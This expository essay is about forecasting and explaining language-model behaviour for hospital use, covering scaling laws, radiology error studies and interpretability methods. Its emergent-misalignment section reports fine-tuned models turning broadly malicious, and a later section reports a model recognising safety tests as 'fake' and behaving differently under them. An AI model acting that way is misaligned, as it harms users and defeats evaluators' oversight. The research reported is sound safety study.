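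Underspecification would explain the pattern in the Pythia models. A training text contains millions of examples of "the", so models trained on it will differ little in how they use the word. The same text may contain only a handful of sentences about a rare drug, and many settings of the weights will fit those sentences equally well but give different answers about the next patient.

A single record of a patient with only one of the signs would distinguish the two neurons. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of the cases in which training did not determine its behaviour, so an assessor has to guess which cases those are.

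### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

A supplier of clinical software can fine-tune a general model on medical questions and answers instead of pretraining its own. Because the examples are about medicine, one might expect fine-tuning to change only the model's behaviour on medical topics.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that such changes can spread beyond the fine-tuning task. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Broadly harmful behaviour that arises from a narrow fault in the training examples is called emergent misalignment.

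Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in place of bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer in each field, using three random seeds for each combination, and asked each copy 44 test questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

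Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, one copy answered a request for quick ways to make money by proposing a bank robbery. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for checking medical training examples, because a reviewer would catch obvious errors, such as advice never to see a doctor, but could miss subtle ones.

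About ten of the 44 test questions concerned health, so the copies trained on bad health advice were tested partly on the subject of their training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) avoids this problem by using 168 questions from outside the fields of training, with eight answers to each. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave 360 misaligned answers out of 1,344 (26.8 per cent). The rates for bad advice on finance and sports were 34.5 and 27.3 per cent.

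The same paper compared pairs of fixed answers, one acceptable and one misaligned, all taken from the medical model's output. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the acceptable one in all 50 main pairs, and fine-tuning on bad sports advice did so in 49. The three unrelated sets of bad advice therefore shifted the model in much the same direction.

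*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues (2025), among others, produced the effect with incorrect medical advice. It also reports that the effect recurs across model families and datasets, and even when fine-tuning trains only a tiny addition to the weights. Wang and colleagues obtained the effect without having the model copy wrong sentences. They trained o3-mini, another OpenAI model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each.

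These experiments deliberately used bad advice, so they don't show that ordinary medical fine-tuning is dangerous. When the data was written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When the data mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the share that was incorrect. The misalignment was also easy to undo. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it.

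But the ease of the repair should also concern an assessor. If 200 examples can change how a model answers questions on almost any subject, a test of the general model doesn't cover a version that the supplier has since fine-tuned. Testing the fine-tuned version only on the subject of the fine-tuning isn't enough either. If a supplier trains a model on questions about dosing, some with subtly wrong answers, and the hospital checks only doses, it could miss a change in how the model replies to a patient who writes that she no longer wants to live. The hospital couldn't detect that change from the configuration file, which would look the same before and after the fine-tuning.

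### What carries over to a retrained model

If the supplier lost the weights of a model that the hospital had tested, and retrained it with the same architecture and data but a new seed, much of what the hospital knew would probably still hold. The new model should score within a few points of the old one, although the gap could reach 9 points on some tests. A larger model and better data should still help, and fine-tuning should still change the model's behaviour in the same direction.

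The similarity between seeds extends to parts of the models' inner workings. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to extract grammatical and other linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' intermediate values. How much information the classifiers could extract, and when in training it became available, varied little from seed to seed.

The supplier might also by chance get a run like the two that went wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues could recognise those two from statistics of their weights, which began to look unusual well before the scores fell. But predicting the final score reliably required data from the first 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. An assessor can more simply ask for the training loss record, where the jumps are visible.

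The hospital could not assume that the new model would get the same questions wrong, refuse the same requests or handle rare words in the same way. The swap experiment in the previous section suggests that the models might also differ on inputs longer than those used in training. If the old model had correctly warned that methotrexate can build up when the kidneys fail, the hospital would still have to check whether the new model gives the same warning.

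## The view that behaviour can be forecast from scale and training loss

Supporters of this view argue that they can forecast a model's overall score without understanding its individual weights, because performance averaged over many questions follows regular curves as models grow. The overall score also usually changes little from one seed to another. A life insurer similarly forecasts how many of its 100,000 customers will die next year without examining any of them.

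Developers want curves that forecast a model's performance because a very large model costs too much to train repeatedly with different settings. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained much smaller models by the same methods, fitted curves to their results and used them to forecast the large model's results. OpenAI also argues that a rough forecast of a model's abilities, made before training, helps with decisions about safety and release.

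### The scaling law for loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or test scores to the size of a model, its data and the computation spent on training. The standard one for loss comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*L* is the loss on new text, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained.

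*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Some loss would remain because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict which town follows the words "the patient was born in". The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training text. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly these terms shrink.

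Suppose, with invented numbers, that *E* is 1.7, the other two terms are 0.2 each, and both exponents are 0.3. The loss is then 2.1. Using ten times as many parameters divides the second term by 10^0.3, which is about 2, so the loss falls to 2.0. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.95. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by about half as much as the one before, and without more text the loss can't fall below 1.9.

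Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, or 8 × 10^22 for Llama 2 7B. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore use the formula to choose between a larger model and more text. Researchers have disagreed even about this choice. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers then trained several large models on too little text, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

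Forecasting the loss of a much larger model is harder than choosing its size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes a set of training runs well when fitted to all of them. When the researchers fitted it only to the smaller runs, its forecasts for the larger ones got worse as the gap in computation widened.

### From loss to a test score

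A predicted loss is of little use to a hospital, so developers usually convert it into a predicted test score. They first use the scaling law and the planned amount of training computation to predict the model's loss on either general text or the correct answers to the test questions. They then predict the score from that loss, using a second curve fitted to existing models. Meta forecast Llama 3's multiple-choice scores this way.

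The second curve is often S-shaped:

accuracy = floor + rise / (1 + e^(*k* × (loss − midpoint))).

The floor is the score expected from guessing, the rise is the most that a model can add to it, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, a test has four options per question, a floor of 0.25, a rise of 0.7, a midpoint of 2.2 and a *k* of 10. A model with a loss of 2.4 scores 33 per cent, one with 2.2 scores 60 per cent, and one with 2.0 scores 87 per cent.

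The curve is so steep in the middle that a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the forecast. If the scaling law predicts a loss of 2.2 but the finished model reaches 2.15, the forecast of 60 per cent is almost 9 points too low.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

In one of the best-known forecasts of this kind, from 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. It based the forecast on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data.

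OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

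Another trend reversed altogether. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether somebody was right to accept a bet. Suppose a man had a 90 per cent chance of winning £100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing £10, and he lost. He was still right to accept, since such a bet gains £89 on average. The model first sees solved examples that are correct but misleading, and they can suggest that a bet was right whenever it won. (A doctor who judges an operation only by whether the patient survived makes the same mistake.)

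*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models scored near chance on this task and that larger ones, starting at about 10^22 training operations, scored below chance. GPT-4 did well, although extrapolating from that trend would have predicted a poor score. OpenAI cites the case as evidence that some abilities remain hard to predict. It also notes that performance on an individual HumanEval problem may occasionally get worse as models grow, even while the average improves.

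An outside assessor could not have made any of these forecasts, because they depended on a series of smaller models trained with the same methods. OpenAI also did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training computation.

### Forecasting scores directly

More recent work gives the view better support. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the intermediate loss, because an error in the first step carries over into the second. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they found that

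−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*,

where *C* is the training computation, *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark, and *Q* is the accuracy after a correction for guessing. The correction sets *Q* to 0 for a model that guesses and to 1 for a perfect one.

If *α* is 0.3, using ten times the computation halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of *Q*. A tenfold increase would therefore raise a *Q* of 0.5 to 0.71, and another would raise it to 0.84. On a test with four options, accuracy would rise from 62.5 to 78 and then 88 per cent.

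Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller runs and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. They compared the formula with an older, more flexible one whose curve can bend once. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Error of the simple formula | Error of the flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
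| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 2.0 | 2.5 |

An average error of 2 points is impressive for a formula with only two constants. But each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, so a forecaster would still have to choose between them. The extrapolation was also by a factor of only 6.7, compared with 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast. Krajewski and colleagues excluded results close to chance from the fit because those results varied too much.

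These forecasts are for models straight from pretraining, whereas a clinical product has usually been trained further. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 model versions that developers had fine-tuned in many different ways. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the 98th-percentile score among models with a given amount of pretraining computation. They then checked whether a curve of this score against computation, fitted to models from one period, still held for models released in the next.

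The curve was intended to lie above 98 per cent of models' scores, and on four benchmarks the share of newer models below it was within 2 percentage points of that figure. On a test of difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models often scored lower than smaller ones before fine-tuning, while the best scores after fine-tuning rose much more steadily with computation. The curve therefore indicates what a skilled developer could achieve with a given amount of computation, but the supplier's own model may score well below it.

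### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

Forecasts from small models work only if abilities grow gradually. In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which models below a certain size score near chance while larger models succeed. Researchers call the ability to do such tasks emergent. If the ability to adjust doses for kidney function were emergent, developers could not predict it from tests of small models.

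Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that a jump can come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is a ten-token dosing instruction that counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p* once the earlier ones are right, it gets the whole instruction right with probability *p*^10.

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Probability of getting all ten right |
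|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

Between the first row and the second, the loss falls by about 0.12 and the score rises by 24 points. Between the second and the third, the loss falls by slightly less, but the score rises by about 55 points. A model with a probability of 0.5 per token would get the whole instruction right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test of 200 questions.

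*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a scaling law from the same idea. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens is equivalent to adding up their losses. If every token's loss shrinks towards zero as the same power of model size, then

probability of a correct answer = e^(−*c*/*N*^*a*),

where *c* is a constant for the question. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives a formula of the same form as OpenAI's for HumanEval and Krajewski and colleagues' for accuracy.

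This arithmetic explains how steady progress on single tokens can look like a sudden jump in the score. Evaluators can correct for this by measuring accuracy on single tokens and calculating the strict score from it. But a hospital could not rely on token accuracy alone, because an instruction to take methotrexate "daily" instead of "weekly" could have nine of its ten tokens right and still kill the patient.

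Multiplying token probabilities can't explain scores that fall as models grow, because the product can only rise if every token becomes more likely to be right. Finer scores don't remove every jump either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites a later study in which some abilities still appeared suddenly. Krajewski and colleagues mention work that links such jumps to particular levels of loss, which would make the jumps real changes in the models.

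### How often the curves are regular

To find out how common the exceptions are, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models in 2024. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, a straight line closely fitted the relation between loss and score after a simple transformation of the loss. Such a line is easy to extend to larger models. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

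Details of the set-up also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one research project but went up and down in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The text used to measure the loss could also change which training collection looked better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one collection looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on program code.

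Krajewski and colleagues could fit a curve to all 12 of their benchmarks, while the broader count found regular scaling in only 39 per cent, probably in part because the methods differed. Krajewski and colleagues trained their models to a consistent recipe and chose widely used benchmarks. The 39 per cent count covers a broader collection and includes even clean S-shaped jumps among the irregular results. Lourie, Hu and Cho also allow that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. For now, a supplier that relies on a curve for a clinical task would have to show that the task follows one.

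Researchers tried to improve the forecasts in two papers from 2026. *Small-Scale Experiments* traces many failures of the law for loss to poorly chosen training settings, such as the step size in gradient descent. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

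Small models need this effort because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The result supports the scaling law for loss in small models, but the researchers warn that extending the curve magnifies small errors. They don't claim to have made test scores predictable, and for those they rely on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same data do about equally well on questions when their loss on text is equal.

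*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network that learns from past training runs. The network takes a model's scores from the first fifth of a new run, together with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and forecasts the scores for the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped formula, even though the formula had the advantage of using the true losses from later in the run.

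Part of the gain came from looking at individual tokens, because two models can have the same average loss but do well on different tokens. The network also gives a range for each forecast, which should contain the true score 80 per cent of the time and did so 77.6 per cent of the time. On model families not used in the fitting, the S-shaped formula's error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models, while the network did much better.

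An assessor could use such a forecast only if the supplier recorded scores and token probabilities during training. By the time a model reaches the hospital, its training is over, and measuring its final score is easier than forecasting it.

### Accuracy and dangerous errors in radiology

Even a perfect forecast of accuracy would not separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, because accuracy counts every wrong answer the same. In radiology, one wrong answer may lead to a harmless extra scan and another to an untreated tumour. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy follow different scaling laws in clinical large language models*, tested whether dangerous errors decline as accuracy improves.

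Thirty-four models each answered 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology under six conditions, giving 40,800 answers. Before the test, a radiologist had judged all 865 answer options and marked 289 as high-risk because acting on them could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement.

In the simplest condition, the model received only the question. In two others, it also received a short explanation that the radiologist had written to support the correct answer, either alone or with a distracting sentence added. In two more, software looked up material in Radiopaedia, an online reference work, through either a simple search or a multi-step process. In the last, the model received a very long context.

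The table shows averages over the 34 models, in per cent. A confident dangerous error is a wrong, clinically risky answer that a model gives consistently when asked the same question repeatedly.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
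| Simple search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Search in several steps | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Very long context | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

Accuracy and safety often improve together, but not always. When given the radiologist's explanation, all 34 models became more accurate and made fewer high-risk errors. The multi-step search, however, was 2.1 points more accurate than the simple search but produced more high-risk errors and more dangerous answers given with confidence. A hospital that chose between the two searches by accuracy would pick the one that gives more dangerous answers.

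Wind and colleagues found something similar when they let groups of three models vote. Without any reference material, a group of mid-sized models (24 to 32 billion parameters each) answered 173 of the 200 questions correctly and made 9 high-risk errors. A group of much larger models, one of which had 675 billion parameters, answered 171 correctly and made 15 high-risk errors. A forecast of accuracy would have been nearly the same for both groups. But the gap of six errors could easily be chance, and with the simple search the larger models made 10 high-risk errors and the mid-sized ones made 11.

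Despite the paper's title, Wind and colleagues fitted no scaling laws. They call their comparison of model sizes descriptive, since the 34 models also differ in training data, architecture and fine-tuning. The radiologist wrote the explanations knowing the correct answers, so those results are the best that reference material could achieve, and search software cannot be relied on to match them. The high-risk labels are also uncertain, because a second radiologist who had not seen the first one's labels agreed on only 59.8 per cent of the options.

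All the questions were text with fixed answer options, so the error rates don't apply to reading images or writing reports. But the study shows that the more accurate of two systems can make dangerous errors more often, so a hospital would have to measure both.

### Which patients receive the errors

The high-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When the models saw only the question, each of the 15 worst questions drew high-risk answers from more than half of the models. On the worst question, which concerned a child's brain or nervous system, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. Wind and colleagues' counts imply that these 15 questions, 7.5 per cent of the test, accounted for about 46 per cent of all high-risk errors.

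If patients resembling those in the 15 questions are rare, a model can harm many of them without much effect on its average, as with the kidney patients in the first section. For any group of patients,

overall error rate = (group's share of questions × error rate in the group) + (others' share × error rate among the others).

A forecast gives only the overall error rate. When a group's share of the questions is smaller than that rate, the forecast is compatible with any error rate within the group, from 0 to 100 per cent.

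A model that makes fewer errors overall can still make more errors for some groups. Suppose a hospital asks a model 10,000 questions a year, 300 of them about children, and the model gets 400 wrong, including 12 about children. The supplier then replaces it with a larger model whose error rate is 3 per cent, as the supplier forecast, and the total falls to 300. Wrong answers to questions about children could still rise from 12 to 90 if those about adults fell from 388 to 210. OpenAI's remark about single HumanEval problems describes the same possibility on a smaller scale.

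Supporters of forecasting could reply that developers should fit a separate curve for each group. This would help with groups that somebody has thought of and collected questions for. However, each new curve might also be irregular, and it would still forecast an average. A curve for children, for example, would forecast the average over all children.

The model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. When Wind and colleagues tested it without reference material, its average confidence was 95.3 per cent for correct answers and 87.8 per cent for high-risk errors. A doctor who saw a confidence of 90 per cent could not tell whether the answer was correct or a high-risk error.

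A separate program can do somewhat better at predicting which questions a model will get wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which Burnell and colleagues used GPT-3 models' earlier results on data-tidying tasks to estimate the chance of success on each new item. By rejecting items with an estimated chance below 1 per cent, they avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. The remaining failures got through, and the researchers needed a record of how the models had answered similar items to make the estimates.

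## The view that behaviour can be read from the weights

A record of a model's earlier answers helps predict its answers only to similar questions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's outputs by the computations its weights carry out, hope to predict its answers to other questions too. Once training ends, the weights determine every step between a question and the probabilities for the next token, so a good enough account of those steps would cover questions that nobody has tested.

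Doctors sometimes predict a drug's effects from how the body handles it. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear methotrexate from the blood can foresee trouble in a patient with kidney disease, even if no trial has covered that patient's combination of illnesses. Without that knowledge, the doctor would have to find a trial of similar patients. A comparable account of a language model would have to predict its behaviour correctly and be short enough for people to use, which means far shorter than the 13.5 gigabytes of weights in Llama 2 7B.

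### Why single neurons mislead

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot read a model's behaviour from its weights by finding out what each neuron responds to and then tracing the connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as a likely reason. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and as a result each neuron takes part in several.

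An invented network with two neurons can represent three concepts in this way.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 1 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Headache | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a note mentions two of the concepts, their values add together. A note about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure produces 0.5 on neuron 1 and 0.87 on neuron 2, and a note about a pregnant woman with a headache produces 0.5 and −0.87. Somebody who watched only neuron 1 would see 0.5 for both notes.

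The pair of values does contain the answer. To score a concept, you multiply each value by the concept's corresponding number and add the two results. For the woman with high blood pressure, pregnancy and high blood pressure each score 0.5, while headache scores −1. But if a patient has all three, both values are 0, the same as for a patient with none. Superposition works only when few concepts occur at once. This is usually true of text, since a clinical note, for example, is unrelated to most of what a model has learned.

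### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In a real model nobody knows the table of concepts in advance. Researchers try to recover it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that they train on the model's intermediate values. It turns a list of values, *x*, into a longer list of feature strengths, *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

rebuilt *x* = *Vf* + *c*.

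*W* and *V* are tables of numbers, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Each column of *V* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

loss = (squared difference between *x* and rebuilt *x*) + *λ* × (sum of the strengths in *f*).

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features describe any one text. Researchers choose the penalty's size, *λ*. The directions must keep a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *V*. After training, researchers label each feature, for example "pregnancy", by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

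The penalty can also distort the result. In the two-neuron network, suppose *λ* is 0.1 and the autoencoder has one feature for each concept. It can rebuild the values for the pregnant woman with high blood pressure exactly by using two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 0.2. A single feature that pointed directly at 0.5 and 0.87 would also rebuild them exactly, for a penalty of only 0.1. If such patients are common in the training text, the autoencoder may learn "pregnant with high blood pressure" as one feature, even though the network represents two concepts. The features therefore depend partly on the text and the penalty that the researchers chose.

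### From features to an attribution graph

An autoencoder describes the values at one point in a model but not how the model computes the next values from them. To describe that computation, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders. A transcoder is a wider layer trained to imitate a whole feed-forward layer with only a few of its units active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a version in which each unit takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

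The researchers replace all the feed-forward parts of a model with transcoder features to build a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add corrections, called error nodes, that make the two models agree exactly on that prompt. They also hold the attention proportions at their original values.

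With attention held fixed, the input to each feature becomes a simple sum:

input to a feature = sum of (strength of each earlier feature × weight of its connection),

plus similar terms for the tokens and the error nodes. Each term is an arrow in the attribution graph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for a disease of pregnancy receives 3 from "pregnancy", 2 from "high blood pressure" and 0.3 from "headache". Its input is 5.3, and the graph implies that without the pregnancy feature it would drop to 2.3.

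Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the nodes that contribute least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group similar features by hand. The connected features that produce an answer are also called a circuit, but these circuits are largely unrelated to those in the complexity theorems.

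The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers check it against the original model. They suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original and see whether the later features and the answer change as the graph implies. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order.

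### A diagnosis traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one simple case, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

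One of their medical prompts describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are mildly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask her about. Its most probable answer was visual disturbances, and the next was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure.

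The prompt does not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features that normally respond to it were active. Features for pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by those for blood pressure, and the other findings contributed much less. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two in the model's answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause such pain, were active at the same time.

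Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms became inactive, and the most probable answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis, gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features caused the original answer, because merely damaging the model would more likely have produced an unrelated answer or nonsense.

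This was a textbook case with an obvious candidate diagnosis, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. They describe three more.

| Patient | Model's question | Features in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 35 with a severe headache that began at the gym | Neck stiffness | Bleeding around the brain, and also meningitis, which was unlikely here |
| Woman of 24 with fever, confusion, headache and a stiff neck | Rash | Meningitis, activated by the stiff neck |
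| Man of 45 who is tired and breathless, with swollen ankles | Chest pain | Heart failure, and also acute coronary syndrome, with only weak input from his symptoms |

Asking the third patient about chest pain is an excellent choice because it helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. But the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model's answer came from comparing the two diagnoses or reflected how dangerous one of them is.

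The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published cases from these successes. When the method works, an experienced person can usually understand the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. If that success rate held for clinical notes, an assessor who traced the answers to 200 notes could expect about 50 usable accounts, each explaining the answer to a single note.

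### Evidence grades that models do not state

Researchers use a linear probe to detect a single property across thousands of texts. The probe multiplies each of the model's intermediate values by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the property is present. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, used such probes on 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The study collected 20,611 clinical claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low for the strength of the evidence behind it. The probe predicted the grade from the model's activity at the last token of the claim. In a separate test, the model had to state the grade itself. The table compares the medians for the probe and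 for the stated grades. The second column leaves out six models because they gave no usable grades.

| Measure | Probe | Grade stated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 47.1% | 22.2% |
| Rank correlation with the true grade | 0.34 | −0.03 |

The rank correlation is better evidence for the probe than the accuracy in the first row. That accuracy is well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four grades, but always answering "low" would have scored 48.5 per cent, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The rank correlation shows that the models' internal activity contains some information about the order of the grades, and that their stated grades contain practically none.

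The models may also have had little chance of stating the right grade. About 96 per cent of the grades came from a database of trials. The study ranked these trials against one another by a risk-of-bias score and graded the best group moderate, the middle group low and the worst group very low. A model can't determine a trial's rank in the database from one sentence about its result. Adding eight graded examples to the prompt did not help.

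The study's controls raise a larger doubt about what the probes had found. Tayebi Arasteh also trained a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences in the claim, with no access to any model. The study scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random claim with a given grade above a random claim without it, averaged over the grades. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The median probe scored 71.8 per cent and the word classifier 78.9. Combining a probe with the word classifier gave a worse result than the word classifier alone for all 22 models.

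When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its score fell to 52 per cent. The models therefore contained the information, but it came largely from the wording of the claims. An assessor could flag weakly supported claims from the text, without the weights.

### Words that a model is disposed to say

A method that Anthropic published in July 2026 needs neither labelled examples nor an autoencoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Jacobian lens. Researchers calculate how a small change to the intermediate values at one layer would change the final layer's values, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. To read the values *h* at some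 position, they compute

word probabilities = softmax(*U* × norm(*J* × *h*)),

where *U* is the model's own output table, norm rescales the values, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that these values tend to make the model say in general, whether or not it is about to say them. Without the averaging, the list would mix this general tendency with the effect of the values in one particular text.

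When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other examples, the words indicated a bug in code or a hidden instruction in search results. When the researchers suppressed the directions the lens had found, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. These directions therefore affect the model's answers as well as describing them.

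The most important finding for an assessor is that the lists included "fake" and "fictional" during some safety evaluations, and that suppressing the corresponding directions could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. A model that behaves well in a test because it represents the test as a test may behave differently on a ward, and an assessor could not tell this from its answers alone.

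Gurnee and colleagues regard the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its basic form can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. Long drug and disease names often take up several tokens, though the researchers describe extensions for longer expressions. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly unreadable.

### The part that remains unexplained

All these methods leave out some of the computation. In an attribution graph, the error nodes contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious software, written in scrambled letters, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not explain the refusal. Clinical notes full of abbreviations and typing errors might cause a similar problem.

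Holding attention fixed creates another gap. When the researchers asked the model in which year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph for the correct answer, B, showed a feature that marks the correct option but not how the model had found it, because that step took place in attention. All 200 questions in the radiology study by Wind and colleagues were also multiple-choice.

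The features may be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

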